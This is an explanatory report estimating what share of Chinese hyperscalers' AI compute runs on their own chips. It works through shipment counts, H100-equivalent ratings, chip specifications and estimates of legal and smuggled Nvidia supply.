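# How much of Chinese hyperscalers' AI compute runs on in-house chips

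## What does it mean to say that a firm's AI compute runs on in-house chips?

Large AI models run on AI chips, also called accelerators or cards, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Companies install them in data centres by the thousand, and the industry calls the resulting capacity compute. A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centres for its own services and for cloud customers. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance, four of China's hyperscalers, all hold large numbers of chips from the American company Nvidia and also have their own chip programmes. None of them publishes how its compute is split between Nvidia chips and its own.

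Alibaba, an online retailer with a large cloud business, designs its Zhenwu AI chips through its subsidiary T-Head. Baidu, best known for its search engine, designs its Kunlun chips through Kunlunxin. Tencent (messaging and games) and ByteDance (the parent of TikTok) have smaller chip programmes and rely more on chips from other companies.

A chip counts as in-house if the hyperscaler, or a subsidiary it controls, designed it, regardless of who manufactures it. That control could change. Baidu's Kunlunxin filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in January 2026 and Alibaba's T-Head in September, and CNA's *Alibaba AI chip unit T-Head files for Hong Kong IPO* reported that Alibaba had yet to settle what stake it would keep. T-Head's Zhenwu chips would stay in-house if Alibaba sold a minority stake, but would become bought-in if it gave up control. The label also depends on whose data centre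 the chip is in. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site relaying the American outlet The Information, named Tencent as an existing Kunlunxin customer and ByteDance as a possible one, so a Kunlun card that is in-house at Baidu is bought-in at Tencent.

The three most important outside suppliers are Nvidia, Huawei and Cambricon. Nvidia has sold different models in China as US export rules have changed. Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company, makes the Ascend line. Cambricon is a Chinese chip designer not backed by a hyperscaler. Chips from any Chinese designer count as domestic, so an Ascend card at Alibaba is domestic but not in-house.

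Huawei also runs a cloud on its own chips, but it counts here as a supplier because the other four firms buy or rent its chips, and the question is what those four run on. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia holds Huawei-owned Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Huawei would therefore score close to 100% on any measure of in-house use at that site. Adding it as a fifth hyperscaler would raise the group's average without any change in the chips Alibaba or Tencent use. Huawei is also a large supplier. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that it lacked the capacity to meet demand inside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

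### The fraction and its unit

The in-house share is a fraction:

in-house share = compute from the firm's own chips ÷ compute from all its AI chips

The numerator and denominator of the share are both sums. For each chip model, the estimator multiplies the number of chips by a rating, then adds the results. The usual rating is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of computing for AI, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak operations per second on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. For chips that cannot work at 8 bits, Epoch uses the 16-bit speed. Google's TPUv7 rates about 2.3, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e.

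A hypothetical firm has 100,000 in-house chips rated at 0.15 H100e each and 50,000 Nvidia chips rated at 1.0. The lower rating is realistic. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count of the country's chips by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put T-Head's chips at 0.15 on average. In-house chips make up 67% of the firm's 150,000 chips. They supply 100,000 × 0.15 = 15,000 H100e and the Nvidia chips supply 50,000, so the in-house share of compute is 15,000 ÷ 65,000, or 23%. Quoting the 67% as a share of compute would overstate it almost threefold.

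The table starts from the 23% and changes one choice at a time. The figures in the left-hand column are invented too.

| What the fraction covers | In-house | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips the firm owns in China, by compute | 15,000 H100e | 65,000 H100e | 23% |
| The same chips, by units | 100,000 chips | 150,000 chips | 67% |
| Only last year's additions: 60,000 in-house and 5,000 Nvidia chips | 9,000 H100e | 14,000 H100e | 64% |
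| Only chips the firm's own teams use, if cloud customers rent 60,000 of the in-house chips | 6,000 H100e | 56,000 H100e | 11% |
| Worldwide, if the firm owns 35,000 more Nvidia chips abroad | 15,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 15% |
| Only training, on 10,000 in-house and 40,000 Nvidia chips | 1,500 H100e | 41,500 H100e | 4% |
| Only inference, on the remaining chips in China | 13,500 H100e | 23,500 H100e | 57% |

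The 23% figure measures stock, meaning everything installed at a given date, while the 64% figure measures flow, meaning what the firm adds in a period. Nvidia chips from earlier years stay in the stock long after purchases have shifted to Chinese suppliers, so most of a firm's new chips can be its own while most of its compute is still American. Sales figures can also run ahead of installed compute, because chip vendors book revenue when they deliver, often to a company that assembles servers, and Epoch notes that installation can then take weeks or months more.

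The compute a hyperscaler owns differs from the compute it uses because hyperscalers rent capacity to customers and from other providers. Epoch's database of chip owners "tracks ownership, not usage", so it assigns a rented chip to the cloud company, not the customer. A companion database, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates the compute that AI developers use. It covers five American developers and no Chinese firms.

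Alibaba and Baidu complicate the count further because they sell chips as well as rent them out. A Zhenwu card that a carmaker rents on Alibaba's cloud is part of Alibaba's compute, but a card that the carmaker buys and installs in its own building is not. TrendForce (2026), a market-research firm, relayed a press report that over 60% of T-Head's chips serve commercial customers, without separating rented chips from sold ones. In the Chinese version, 杨 (2026), *消息称阿里平头哥计划明年赴港IPO*, "external commercial customers" make up over 60%, which could be a share of chips or of customers. Subtracting 60% from T-Head's shipments therefore would not give the size of Alibaba's own fleet.

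A firm's in-house share is higher when only compute in China is counted, because the capacity Chinese firms use abroad is overwhelmingly non-Chinese hardware. ChinaTalk's median estimate of all the compute China can access is 2.8 million H100e. More than a third of that is in data centres abroad, with much of it in Southeast Asia and much of it on leading-edge chips. Epoch's total for China excludes capacity that Chinese firms rent from foreign clouds, and it includes smuggled chips only if the user selects that option.

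The in-house share can also differ between training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal values over huge amounts of data, and inference runs the finished model for users. Both use a lot of compute. OpenAI's 2025 compute was split roughly evenly between inference on one side and research and training on the other, by Epoch AI's reading of reported figures. Chinese firms have reason to use their own chips more for inference than for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training while they can get them. The invented firm follows that pattern, with in-house chips providing 4% of its training compute and 57% of its inference compute, or 23% overall.

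In-house and domestic shares can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the same firm buys 20,000 Huawei chips rated at 0.75 H100e each. Its total rises to 80,000 H100e, its in-house share falls from 23% to 19%, and its domestic share rises from 23% to 38%.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Peak 8-bit speed is how fast a chip could run 8-bit operations if its data always arrived on time. Real workloads reach only part of that peak, often less than half, and the fraction depends on factors the rating doesn't measure.

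Inference speed depends mainly on how fast a chip can read its memory, because producing each piece of an answer requires fetching billions of stored values and doing only a few simple calculations on each. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has high memory bandwidth but only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, and it rates about 0.15 H100e. ChinaTalk nevertheless considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving users. A single H20 might therefore match an H100 at inference, although nearly seven H20s make up one H100e.

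Links between chips matter most in training, where thousands of chips work on one model and sit idle if they can't exchange results quickly. They affect inference too, because a large model does not fit on one chip. An 8-bit rating also doesn't reflect how fast a chip runs with other number formats. Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation, for example, can calculate with 4-bit numbers about twice as fast as with 8-bit numbers.

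ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* illustrates these points with a thought experiment in which two countries each hold 2 million H100e. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the best in a few tightly connected sites. The other has about 7 million, mostly weak, with its 50,000 best scattered over several clusters. ChinaTalk concludes that only the first can train the next generation of frontier models. The example is somewhat loaded because the second country has scattered chips as well as slow ones. A single hyperscaler could gather its chips in one place, but the problems with memory and links would remain.

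*Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026), published in November 2026 by an Epoch researcher, offers an alternative unit that compares chips by memory and inter-chip communication as well as raw speed. The index models how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents work with very long contexts. By that measure Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). The links between chips account for a good deal of the difference. The GB300 system, which connects 72 chips, has about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of the B300 system, which uses the same silicon in groups of eight.

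The index is a modeled estimate, not a measurement. When Epoch checked it with the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput, according to the Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index doesn't account for how mature a chip's software is, an omission that probably matters more for Chinese chips than for Nvidia's.

The in-house share, though, is affected only by differences between the two groups of chips. If every chip in the invented firm reached 40% of its peak, the share would still be 23%. If weaker software held the in-house chips to half the fraction of peak that the Nvidia chips reached, the share would drop to 13%. If good memory made each in-house chip worth 0.4 of an H100 for inference, it would climb to 44%. H100e can therefore overstate or understate the in-house share, depending partly on which chips the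 in-house ones are compared with. It will tend to overstate the share on agent workloads when the other chips are Blackwell systems, because it misses most of what Blackwell gains from memory and links.

### Five kinds of evidence

Since no firm publishes the fraction, estimators have to piece it together from five kinds of evidence:

- Tracker counts, from market-research firms such as IDC, show how many cards each designer shipped in a period, but not who installed them or how much compute they supply.
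- Company statements give totals from the one party that knows them, but seldom the mix of models or the number that the firm kept for itself.
- Revenue divided by price yields a chip count where both figures are known, but it fails where a subsidiary supplies its parent at an undisclosed price.
- Reported orders show what buyers mean to take, but not what arrives or when.
- Manufacturing limits, above all the supply of high-bandwidth memory (the fast stacked memory that AI chips need), cap how many chips a designer can make, but leave open who receives them.

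A chip unit's market share does not measure how much of its parent's compute runs on in-house chips. IDC put Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip unit, at 4% of China's data-centre AI chip shipments in the first half of 2026 and Huawei at 28%, according to The Standard's *Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlunxin may defer HK IPO in 2027* (2026). Kunlunxin's 4% includes cards for outside customers, and it is a share of all buyers' purchases, not just Baidu's.

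Company statements often count different things. Alibaba has announced that T-Head had shipped more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips, with over 400 external customers. SMM's *T-Head's Self-Developed AI Chips Gain Traction in Auto Industry* (2026) cites Alibaba's financial report as showing more than 100,000 Zhenwu cards on the company's public cloud. Neither number measures how many chips train and run Alibaba's own models. Baidu (2026) reported that its revenue from GPU cloud, the rental of AI chips, grew 191% in a year, but that figure does not show how much of the revenue came from Baidu's own chips.

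The revenue method works best for Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* gives its Nvidia estimates the highest confidence because Nvidia reports its compute revenue and has also disclosed shipments that serve as a check. Much less data is available for T-Head. Alibaba's chief executive said in March 2026 that T-Head's annualised revenue had passed 10 billion yuan, but according to 杨, T-Head also sells server processors, network cards and storage controllers. Even if all the revenue came from AI chips, the number of cards would depend on their price. At hypothetical prices of 50,000 and 100,000 yuan a card, 10 billion yuan would imply 200,000 and 100,000 cards a year, respectively.

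Orders can mislead when buyers have reasons other than computing to place them. In June 2026, The Information reported that Kunlunxin had asked investors in its planned listing to buy chips worth three to seven times their share subscription. The Straits Times carried the report in *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026), and Reuters could not immediately verify it. Investors who order chips on those terms may mainly want the shares.

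Manufacturing limits can show that a shipment claim is too high. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 is 73 times Huawei's, and Huawei's smaller supply limits how many Ascend chips it can make, regardless of orders. This limit applies to total output, whether Huawei sells a card to Tencent or installs it at Horinger.

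## How many in-house chips have been shipped, and how much compute is that?

Only market trackers count every designer's cards by the same method. IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), which cites IDC data reviewed by Reuters. Nvidia shipped more than half of them.

| Designer | Cards shipped in China, 2025 | Share of all cards | Share of Chinese cards |
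|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 2,200,000 | 55% | |
| AMD | about 160,000 | 4% | |
| Huawei | about 812,000 | 20% | 49% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | about 265,000 | 6.6% | 16% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 116,000 | 2.9% | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 116,000 | 2.9% | 7% |
| Other Chinese designers | about 341,000 | 8.5% | 21% |
| All Chinese designers | about 1,650,000 | 41% | 100% |

T-Head and Kunlunxin together shipped about 381,000 cards, which is 9.5% of all cards and 23% of Chinese ones. These are all the identifiable in-house chips in the count, because Reuters did not name Tencent or ByteDance among the vendors.

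Both percentages are shares of a national market, not of any firm's fleet. Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market* that He Hui, a research director at the consultancy Omdia, attributed T-Head's high shipments partly to "massive internal demand". That suggests Alibaba keeps many of the cards, but it doesn't show how many.

### How a tracker builds its count

Market trackers mainly ask chip designers, server makers and distributors how many units they shipped, compare the answers with company accounts and component orders, and estimate the rest. They rarely publish their calculations. Epoch AI notes that IDC and the other outside analysts it relies on for Cambricon do not publish their models, so it uses their numbers without error bars.

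Cambricon's unit sales provide one check on IDC's figures, because it is a listed company and reports them. According to Epoch, Cambricon's 2025 annual report lists 117,436 units sold across all product lines, compared with IDC's 116,000. Epoch subtracts about 7,200 small chips meant for use outside data centres, which leaves about 110,000 data-centre cards, 5% below IDC's figure. The match is close, but IDC may have used the company's own number. T-Head and Kunlunxin have published no annual unit sales, so outsiders cannot check the figures for them this way.

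The published extracts of IDC's count give no breakdown by chip model. In October 2026, Baptista and Pan wrote in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that IDC had not specified which Nvidia products it counted in the first half of 2026, or whether they included the B200 and B300. US rules bar these advanced chips from China, but smugglers bring them in. A count of shipments to China also misses chips that Chinese firms use in data centres abroad.

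Shipment figures differ in whether they count packages or the pieces of silicon inside them. Nvidia's chief executive announced 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but Epoch halves that total because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Huawei's Ascend 910C also has two pieces per package. IDC appears to have counted packages, since its figure of 812,000 Ascend chips is close to Epoch's estimate of about 800,000. The choice of which cards to include makes a bigger difference. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* covers only "high-end" cloud accelerators, and its growth forecast implies about 900,000 Chinese cards in 2025, a little over half of IDC's total for all Chinese cards.

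### The shift during 2025

Subtracting IDC's figures for the first half of 2025 from its full-year figures gives the second half. Ma reported over 1.9 million units for the first half, with Nvidia at about 62% and Chinese chips at about 35%.

| Period | All cards | Nvidia | Chinese designers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.9 million | 1.18 million (62%) | 0.67 million (35%) | 0.06 million (3%) |
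| Second half of 2025 (derived) | 2.1 million | 1.02 million (49%) | 0.98 million (47%) | 0.10 million (5%) |
| Full year 2025 | 4.0 million | 2.2 million (55%) | 1.65 million (41%) | 0.16 million (4%) |

The Chinese share was therefore near 47% in the second half, 12 points higher than in the first. Rounding in the inputs could move it by about a point either way.

The calculation assumes that Ma's first-half percentages are shares of units rather than money, which Ma doesn't specify. A later figure supports the assumption. Baptista and Pan reported that Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000 in the first half of 2026, which implies about 1.21 million a year earlier. That is 62% to 64% of that earlier half's total, depending on how far above 1.9 million the total was.

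Huawei probably accounts for much of the shift. According to the same report, it shipped more than 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025, which leaves at most about 510,000 for the second half. That is an increase of up to 210,000, or as much as two-thirds of the rise in Chinese shipments. IDC's published figures do not break down T-Head's and Kunlunxin's shipments by half-year.

In the first half of 2026, T-Head shipped about 140,000 cards and Kunlunxin about 80,000, or about 7% and 4% of the 2.008 million total. Their combined share was about 11%, up from about 9.5% for 2025 as a whole. IDC also said that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon made 95% of the 1.016 million accelerators that were not GPUs, the general-purpose design that Nvidia uses. That would be about 965,000 cards, but the four firms' individual shares add up to about 890,000, and rounding explains less than half of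 the gap.

### What each chip can do on paper

Converting card counts into compute requires a rating for each model, and the two in-house designers publish much less than Nvidia does. The table gives peak speeds in trillions of operations per second. "Unpublished" means no dependable public figure exists.

| Chip | 8-bit speed | 16-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Chip-to-chip bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
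| Zhenwu 810E | unpublished | unpublished (about 200 implied) | 96 GB | unpublished | 700 GB/s |
| Zhenwu M890 | unpublished | 600 | 144 GB | unpublished | 800 GB/s |
| Kunlun P800 | unpublished | 345 | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished |
| Ascend 910B | 560–800 | 280–400 | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 392 GB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 1,500–1,600 (assumed) | 780–800 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | about 400 GB/s for each half |
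| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Nvidia H800 | 1,979 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8–4.9 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

The Nvidia rows are the most reliable. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), a paper on number formats in scientific computing, gives the H100's speeds. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with AI chips, gives the H800's memory and link figures, and TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 950 vs Nvidia H200 vs AMD MI300 Instinct* gives the H200's memory figures. The H20's speed is calculated from its score under US export rules, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the width in bits of the numbers it handles. The H20 scores 2,368, so its speed at 16 bits is 2,368 ÷ 16, or 148 trillion operations a second.

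Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for the 910B, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering computing capacity. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found at least four variants in server documentation, with 16-bit speeds from 280 to 400. The slowest has half the memory and memory bandwidth shown in the table. CSET also found that a quarter of the 910B's gain on paper over the previous Ascend came from Huawei counting a type of operation it used to leave out. The 392 GB/s link figure comes from a third-party chip list, EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B*, and is less reliable than the rest of the row.

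Epoch's 8-bit speed for the 910C is for integers, and it assumes the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the chip as supporting 16-bit formats and 8-bit integers, but without dedicated support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the H100 can use for training. A developer who trains in that format on H100s would have to run the 910C at 16 bits, where it performs 800 trillion operations a second, compared with the H100's 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. The 910C's rating would then be 0.40 instead of 0.81.

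T-Head has not published the 810E's speed, but it can be estimated from the next model, the M890. Wccftech's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* gives the M890 a 16-bit speed of 0.6 petaflops, or 600 in the table's units, and relays the company's claim that it has three times the computing performance of the previous generation. The 810E would then reach about 200. This estimate is rough because T-Head may have measured the tripling on some workload rather than in peak speed. Wccftech also puts the M890 at three times the H20, although 600 is four times the H20's 148. Peddie, in *Alibaba's T-Head builds China's Nvidia alternative*, gives the same 0.6 petaflops but attributes 560,000 shipments to the M890, when that is the cumulative total for all Zhenwu chips. The newer V900 doesn't help refine the estimate, because Alibaba announced its 216 GB of memory but not its computing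 speed, according to TechRadar's *Alibaba wants to expand data center capacity past 20 GW by 2032*.

Some published comparisons also mistake the 810E's 700 GB/s inter-chip bandwidth for memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* does this and concludes that the chip has less than a quarter of the H20's memory bandwidth. T-Head's website gives 700 GB/s as the bandwidth between chips, according to Huanqiu's *阿里自研AI芯片“真武”亮相 “通云哥”黄金三角浮出水面* and TrendForce, which names the link as T-Head's proprietary Inter-Chip Network. Yicai Global's *Alibaba's T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance* also lists it as inter-chip bandwidth, and Caixin Global's *Alibaba's New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026) compares it with the A800's 400 GB/s link.

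The hardware also suggests that 700 GB/s is too low for the 810E's memory bandwidth, a correction that matters most for inference. The 810E and the 910B both use HBM2e, a type of high-bandwidth memory. According to CSET's figures, the smallest 910B reaches 800 GB/s with only 32 GB of it, in two stacks, so 700 GB/s would be unusually slow for a card with 96 GB. If T-Head used six stacks of the same size and speed, the 810E's memory bandwidth would be about 2.4 TB/s, or 60% of the H20's. EEFocus also rates the 810E's memory as weaker than the HBM3 in the H20.

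### Converting the 2025 shipments into H100e

For T-Head, the low rating is ChinaTalk's average of 0.15 H100e, the same as the H20's. The high rating, 0.20, comes from the implied speed of 200 and assumes that the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits. This is a better upper figure than 0.32, which the 810E would rate if it matched Nvidia's A800 in arithmetic, as a generous reading of the trade press might suggest. In that case, the M890 would need a speed well over 600 to be three times as fast as the 810E.

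The range is much wider for Kunlunxin. ChinaTalk converted 200,000 Kunlun cards into 25,800 H100e, or 0.13 each. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) gives 16-bit speeds of 128 for the older Kunlun 2 and 345 for the P800. Doubling 128 gives an 8-bit speed of 256, which is 0.13 of the H100's 1,979. ChinaTalk's average therefore matches the older chip and is probably too low for a year in which Kunlunxin was selling many P800s. The same doubling would put the P800 at 0.35, but 8-bit speed isn't always twice the 16-bit speed. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 reportedly has the same 16-bit speed of 345 but an 8-bit speed of only 512, and Epoch rates it at 0.26.

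Nvidia has the largest card count, but its mix of models is the least certain. Legal H20 sales stopped in April 2025. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s in total, and analysts cited by Epoch estimate that it bought about 1 million of those in 2024. That leaves about half a million for 2025, compared with the 2.2 million Nvidia cards IDC counts for that year.

Prices also suggest that many of the other cards were cheaper models. Ma values the first-half market at $16 billion, or about $8,400 a card including servers, while Epoch puts the average 2025 price of an H20 alone at about $11,400. If all 1.18 million Nvidia cards in that half had been H20s, they would have cost about $13.4 billion, leaving only $2.6 billion for the 720,000 other cards and all the servers.

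Cheaper cards can have higher or lower peak speeds than the H20, so the low case rates every Nvidia card at 0.15. The high case assumes that IDC's count includes smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 is 312,000 H100e of smuggled chips, or about 125,000 B200s. Including them raises the average Nvidia rating to about 0.28.

The low estimate of Huawei's rating assumes equal numbers of 910Bs and 910Cs at their lowest speeds, and the high estimate assumes four 910Cs for every 910B at their highest speeds. AMD's range runs from 0.19 for the older MI250X to 0.66 for the MI308X. The ratings for other Chinese designers come from ChinaTalk's conversions, which are uncertain. For example, *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* notes that public sources disagree on the memory bandwidth of Hygon's main AI chip.

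| Designer | Cards | Rating, low–high | H100e, low | H100e, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 0.15–0.28 | 330,000 | 616,000 |
| AMD | 160,000 | 0.19–0.66 | 30,000 | 106,000 |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 0.52–0.73 | 422,000 | 593,000 |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 0.15–0.20 | 40,000 | 53,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 0.13–0.35 | 15,000 | 41,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 0.26–0.35 | 30,000 | 41,000 |
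| Other Chinese | 341,000 | 0.15–0.24 | 51,000 | 82,000 |
| Total | about 4,010,000 | | about 920,000 | about 1,530,000 |

T-Head and Kunlunxin supplied between 55,000 and 94,000 H100e in 2025. They accounted for about 6% of total compute in both the low and high cases, compared with 9.5% of cards. Their share of compute falls to 3.7% if the in-house chips get low ratings and all other chips get high ones, and rises to 9.8% if the ratings are reversed. The upper figure would rise to 11% if Nvidia's cards averaged only 0.10 H100e.

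The drop is steeper among Chinese chips alone, where the two subsidiaries made 23% of the cards but about 10% to 12% of the compute. Most of that is due to Huawei's 910C, which has roughly four to five times the peak 8-bit speed of an 810E. Chinese designers together made 41% of all cards but between 53% and 61% of the H100e in the two cases, largely because the H20 has such a low H100e rating. That rating undervalues the H20 for inference, so the H100e share overstates Chinese designers' position there.

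Peak ratings may also overstate the Chinese chips' performance by different amounts. The 910C is rated at about 80% of an H100 on paper, but DeepSeek researchers concluded that it performs 60% as well, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Using 60% for the 910C in the high case reduces Huawei's total to about 455,000 H100e and raises the in-house share from 6.1% to 6.7%. If the Zhenwu and Kunlun chips also fell about a quarter short of their paper ratings, the share would fall to about 5.1%.

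These figures each cover a single year. ChinaTalk estimated that T-Head and Kunlunxin had together shipped a total of about 670,000 chips by early 2026, equal to about 96,000 H100e. That was 11% of the compute from all Chinese designers and 3.4% of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk thinks China can use, including capacity abroad. Applying the higher ratings to the same chips gives about 164,000 H100e, or just under 6% of the correspondingly larger total.

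## How many Nvidia and Huawei chips are they measured against?

In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China could use a total of 2.8 million H100e of compute, mostly from Nvidia and Huawei chips. The table breaks down this estimate using ChinaTalk's counts and conversions. ChinaTalk took most of its Nvidia and Huawei figures from Epoch AI.

| Part of the fleet | Chips | H100e | When buyers could get them |
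|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 2020 to October 2022 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 | October 2022 to October 2023 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | October 2022 to October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | February 2024 to April 2025 |
| AMD chips | 36,000 | 22,000 | up to April 2025 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | about 265,000 | 452,000 | mostly since 2024, illegally |
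| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | since early 2024 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | since early 2024 |
| T-Head and Kunlunxin | 670,000 | 96,000 | |
| Other Chinese designers | 525,000 | 107,000 | |
| Rented outside China | unknown | 1,026,000 | under US licence since November 2026 |
| Total | | about 2,840,000 | |

ChinaTalk gives only the compute of the smuggled chips from 2025, so their number here is calculated as if they were all B200s. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total is 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, and most of the uncertainty comes from smuggled and rented compute. Its follow-up article gives a rounded total of 2.7 million, although the parts add up to slightly more than 2.8 million.

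Excluding rented compute, the table shows about 4.7 million chips inside China, with a combined 1.82 million H100e of compute. T-Head and Kunlunxin account for 14% of the chips and 5% of the compute.

### Nvidia chips sold legally

BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that writes export rules, restricted sales of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the bandwidth of the links between chips, so Nvidia slowed the links on the A100 and H100 and sold them as the A800 and H800. BIS tightened the arithmetic limits on 17 October 2023, which ended sales of both chips. Nvidia then cut arithmetic speed to make the H20 and shipped it from February 2024 until the US barred it in April 2025.

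The H20 makes up 77% of the legal Nvidia chips in the table but only 51% of their compute. The H800 makes up 6% of the chips and 26% of the compute.

These quantities come from Epoch AI's method of dividing chip revenue by price. In the last quarter before the ban, for instance, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s. At Epoch's price range of $10,000 to $13,000 per chip, that is 350,000 to 460,000 chips.

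The A800 and H800 figures rest on weaker evidence, because Nvidia never reported revenue for either model. Epoch infers their sales from China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was 19% in that period, and judges how buyers divided their spending between the two models. That judgement affects the number of chips more than the compute. At Epoch's prices, one H100e cost roughly $30,000 as an H800 and $39,000 as A800s, so shifting a billion dollars from one model to the other would change the compute it bought by less than a third.

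The US lifted its H20 ban in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, but ChinaTalk counts no H20 sales after April of that year. President Trump made a bigger change in December 2025 by clearing the H200, which matches the H100 in peak speed. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Nvidia had to route each chip through the US for inspection and pay a 25% charge. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse such licences with case-by-case review.

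Chinese rules held sales back too. In December 2025, officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted, and considered letting companies import them only if they also bought Chinese chips. China generally discourages purchases of American AI chips, but in 2026 it made official exceptions for the same three companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

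Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October 2026, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. That was 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, up from less than 1% in the previous quarter, when China first allowed sales. In November, interim chief executive Colette Kress told investors that Nvidia had halted all H200 shipments to China, including those with US approval.

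Epoch's 2025 price range for the H100 and H200 is $22,000 to $30,000. If Chinese buyers paid similar prices, Nvidia sold them roughly 80,000 to 160,000 H200s over the two quarters, with each H200 counting as one H100e. ChinaTalk's April estimate doesn't include these chips.

### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips supply almost as much compute as all legally purchased foreign chips combined (452,000 H100e against 463,000), with about a seventh as many chips. Smugglers have little reason to carry anything but the most powerful models.

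ChinaTalk estimated 2024 and 2025 separately. For 2024 it used the median estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which gave a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk assumed these were mainly H100s and H200s and counted each as one H100e.

For 2025 it ran a simulation that picked a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, added the values up, and repeated this 200,000 times. The median was 312,000 H100e. That was 30% more than the previous estimate of 240,000, and the increase came from a single criminal case, in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia servers to China. ChinaTalk valued the scheme at $2.6 billion, while Epoch puts it at a minimum of $500 million and possibly as much as $2.5 billion.

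Epoch AI's own median estimate of smuggled compute, summarised in *Geopolitics of AI*, is 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, but ChinaTalk's range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million overlaps most of Epoch's, so the estimates are compatible. Neither is precise enough to settle whether China has smuggled more compute than it has bought legally.

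Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers this $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling. Its server prices imply about $35,000 per H100 and $44,000 to $49,000 per B200, so $3.2 billion would buy 90,000 to 180,000 H100e. Black-market mark-ups would lower that range, and smuggling through other countries would add to it.

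Nobody has published a breakdown of who owns the smuggled chips. Epoch AI treats their buyers as a separate category and does not know how much they overlap with China's legal buyers. It believes most of the chips passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies. Some of the smuggled compute could therefore belong to small Chinese clouds, which might rent it to a hyperscaler.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

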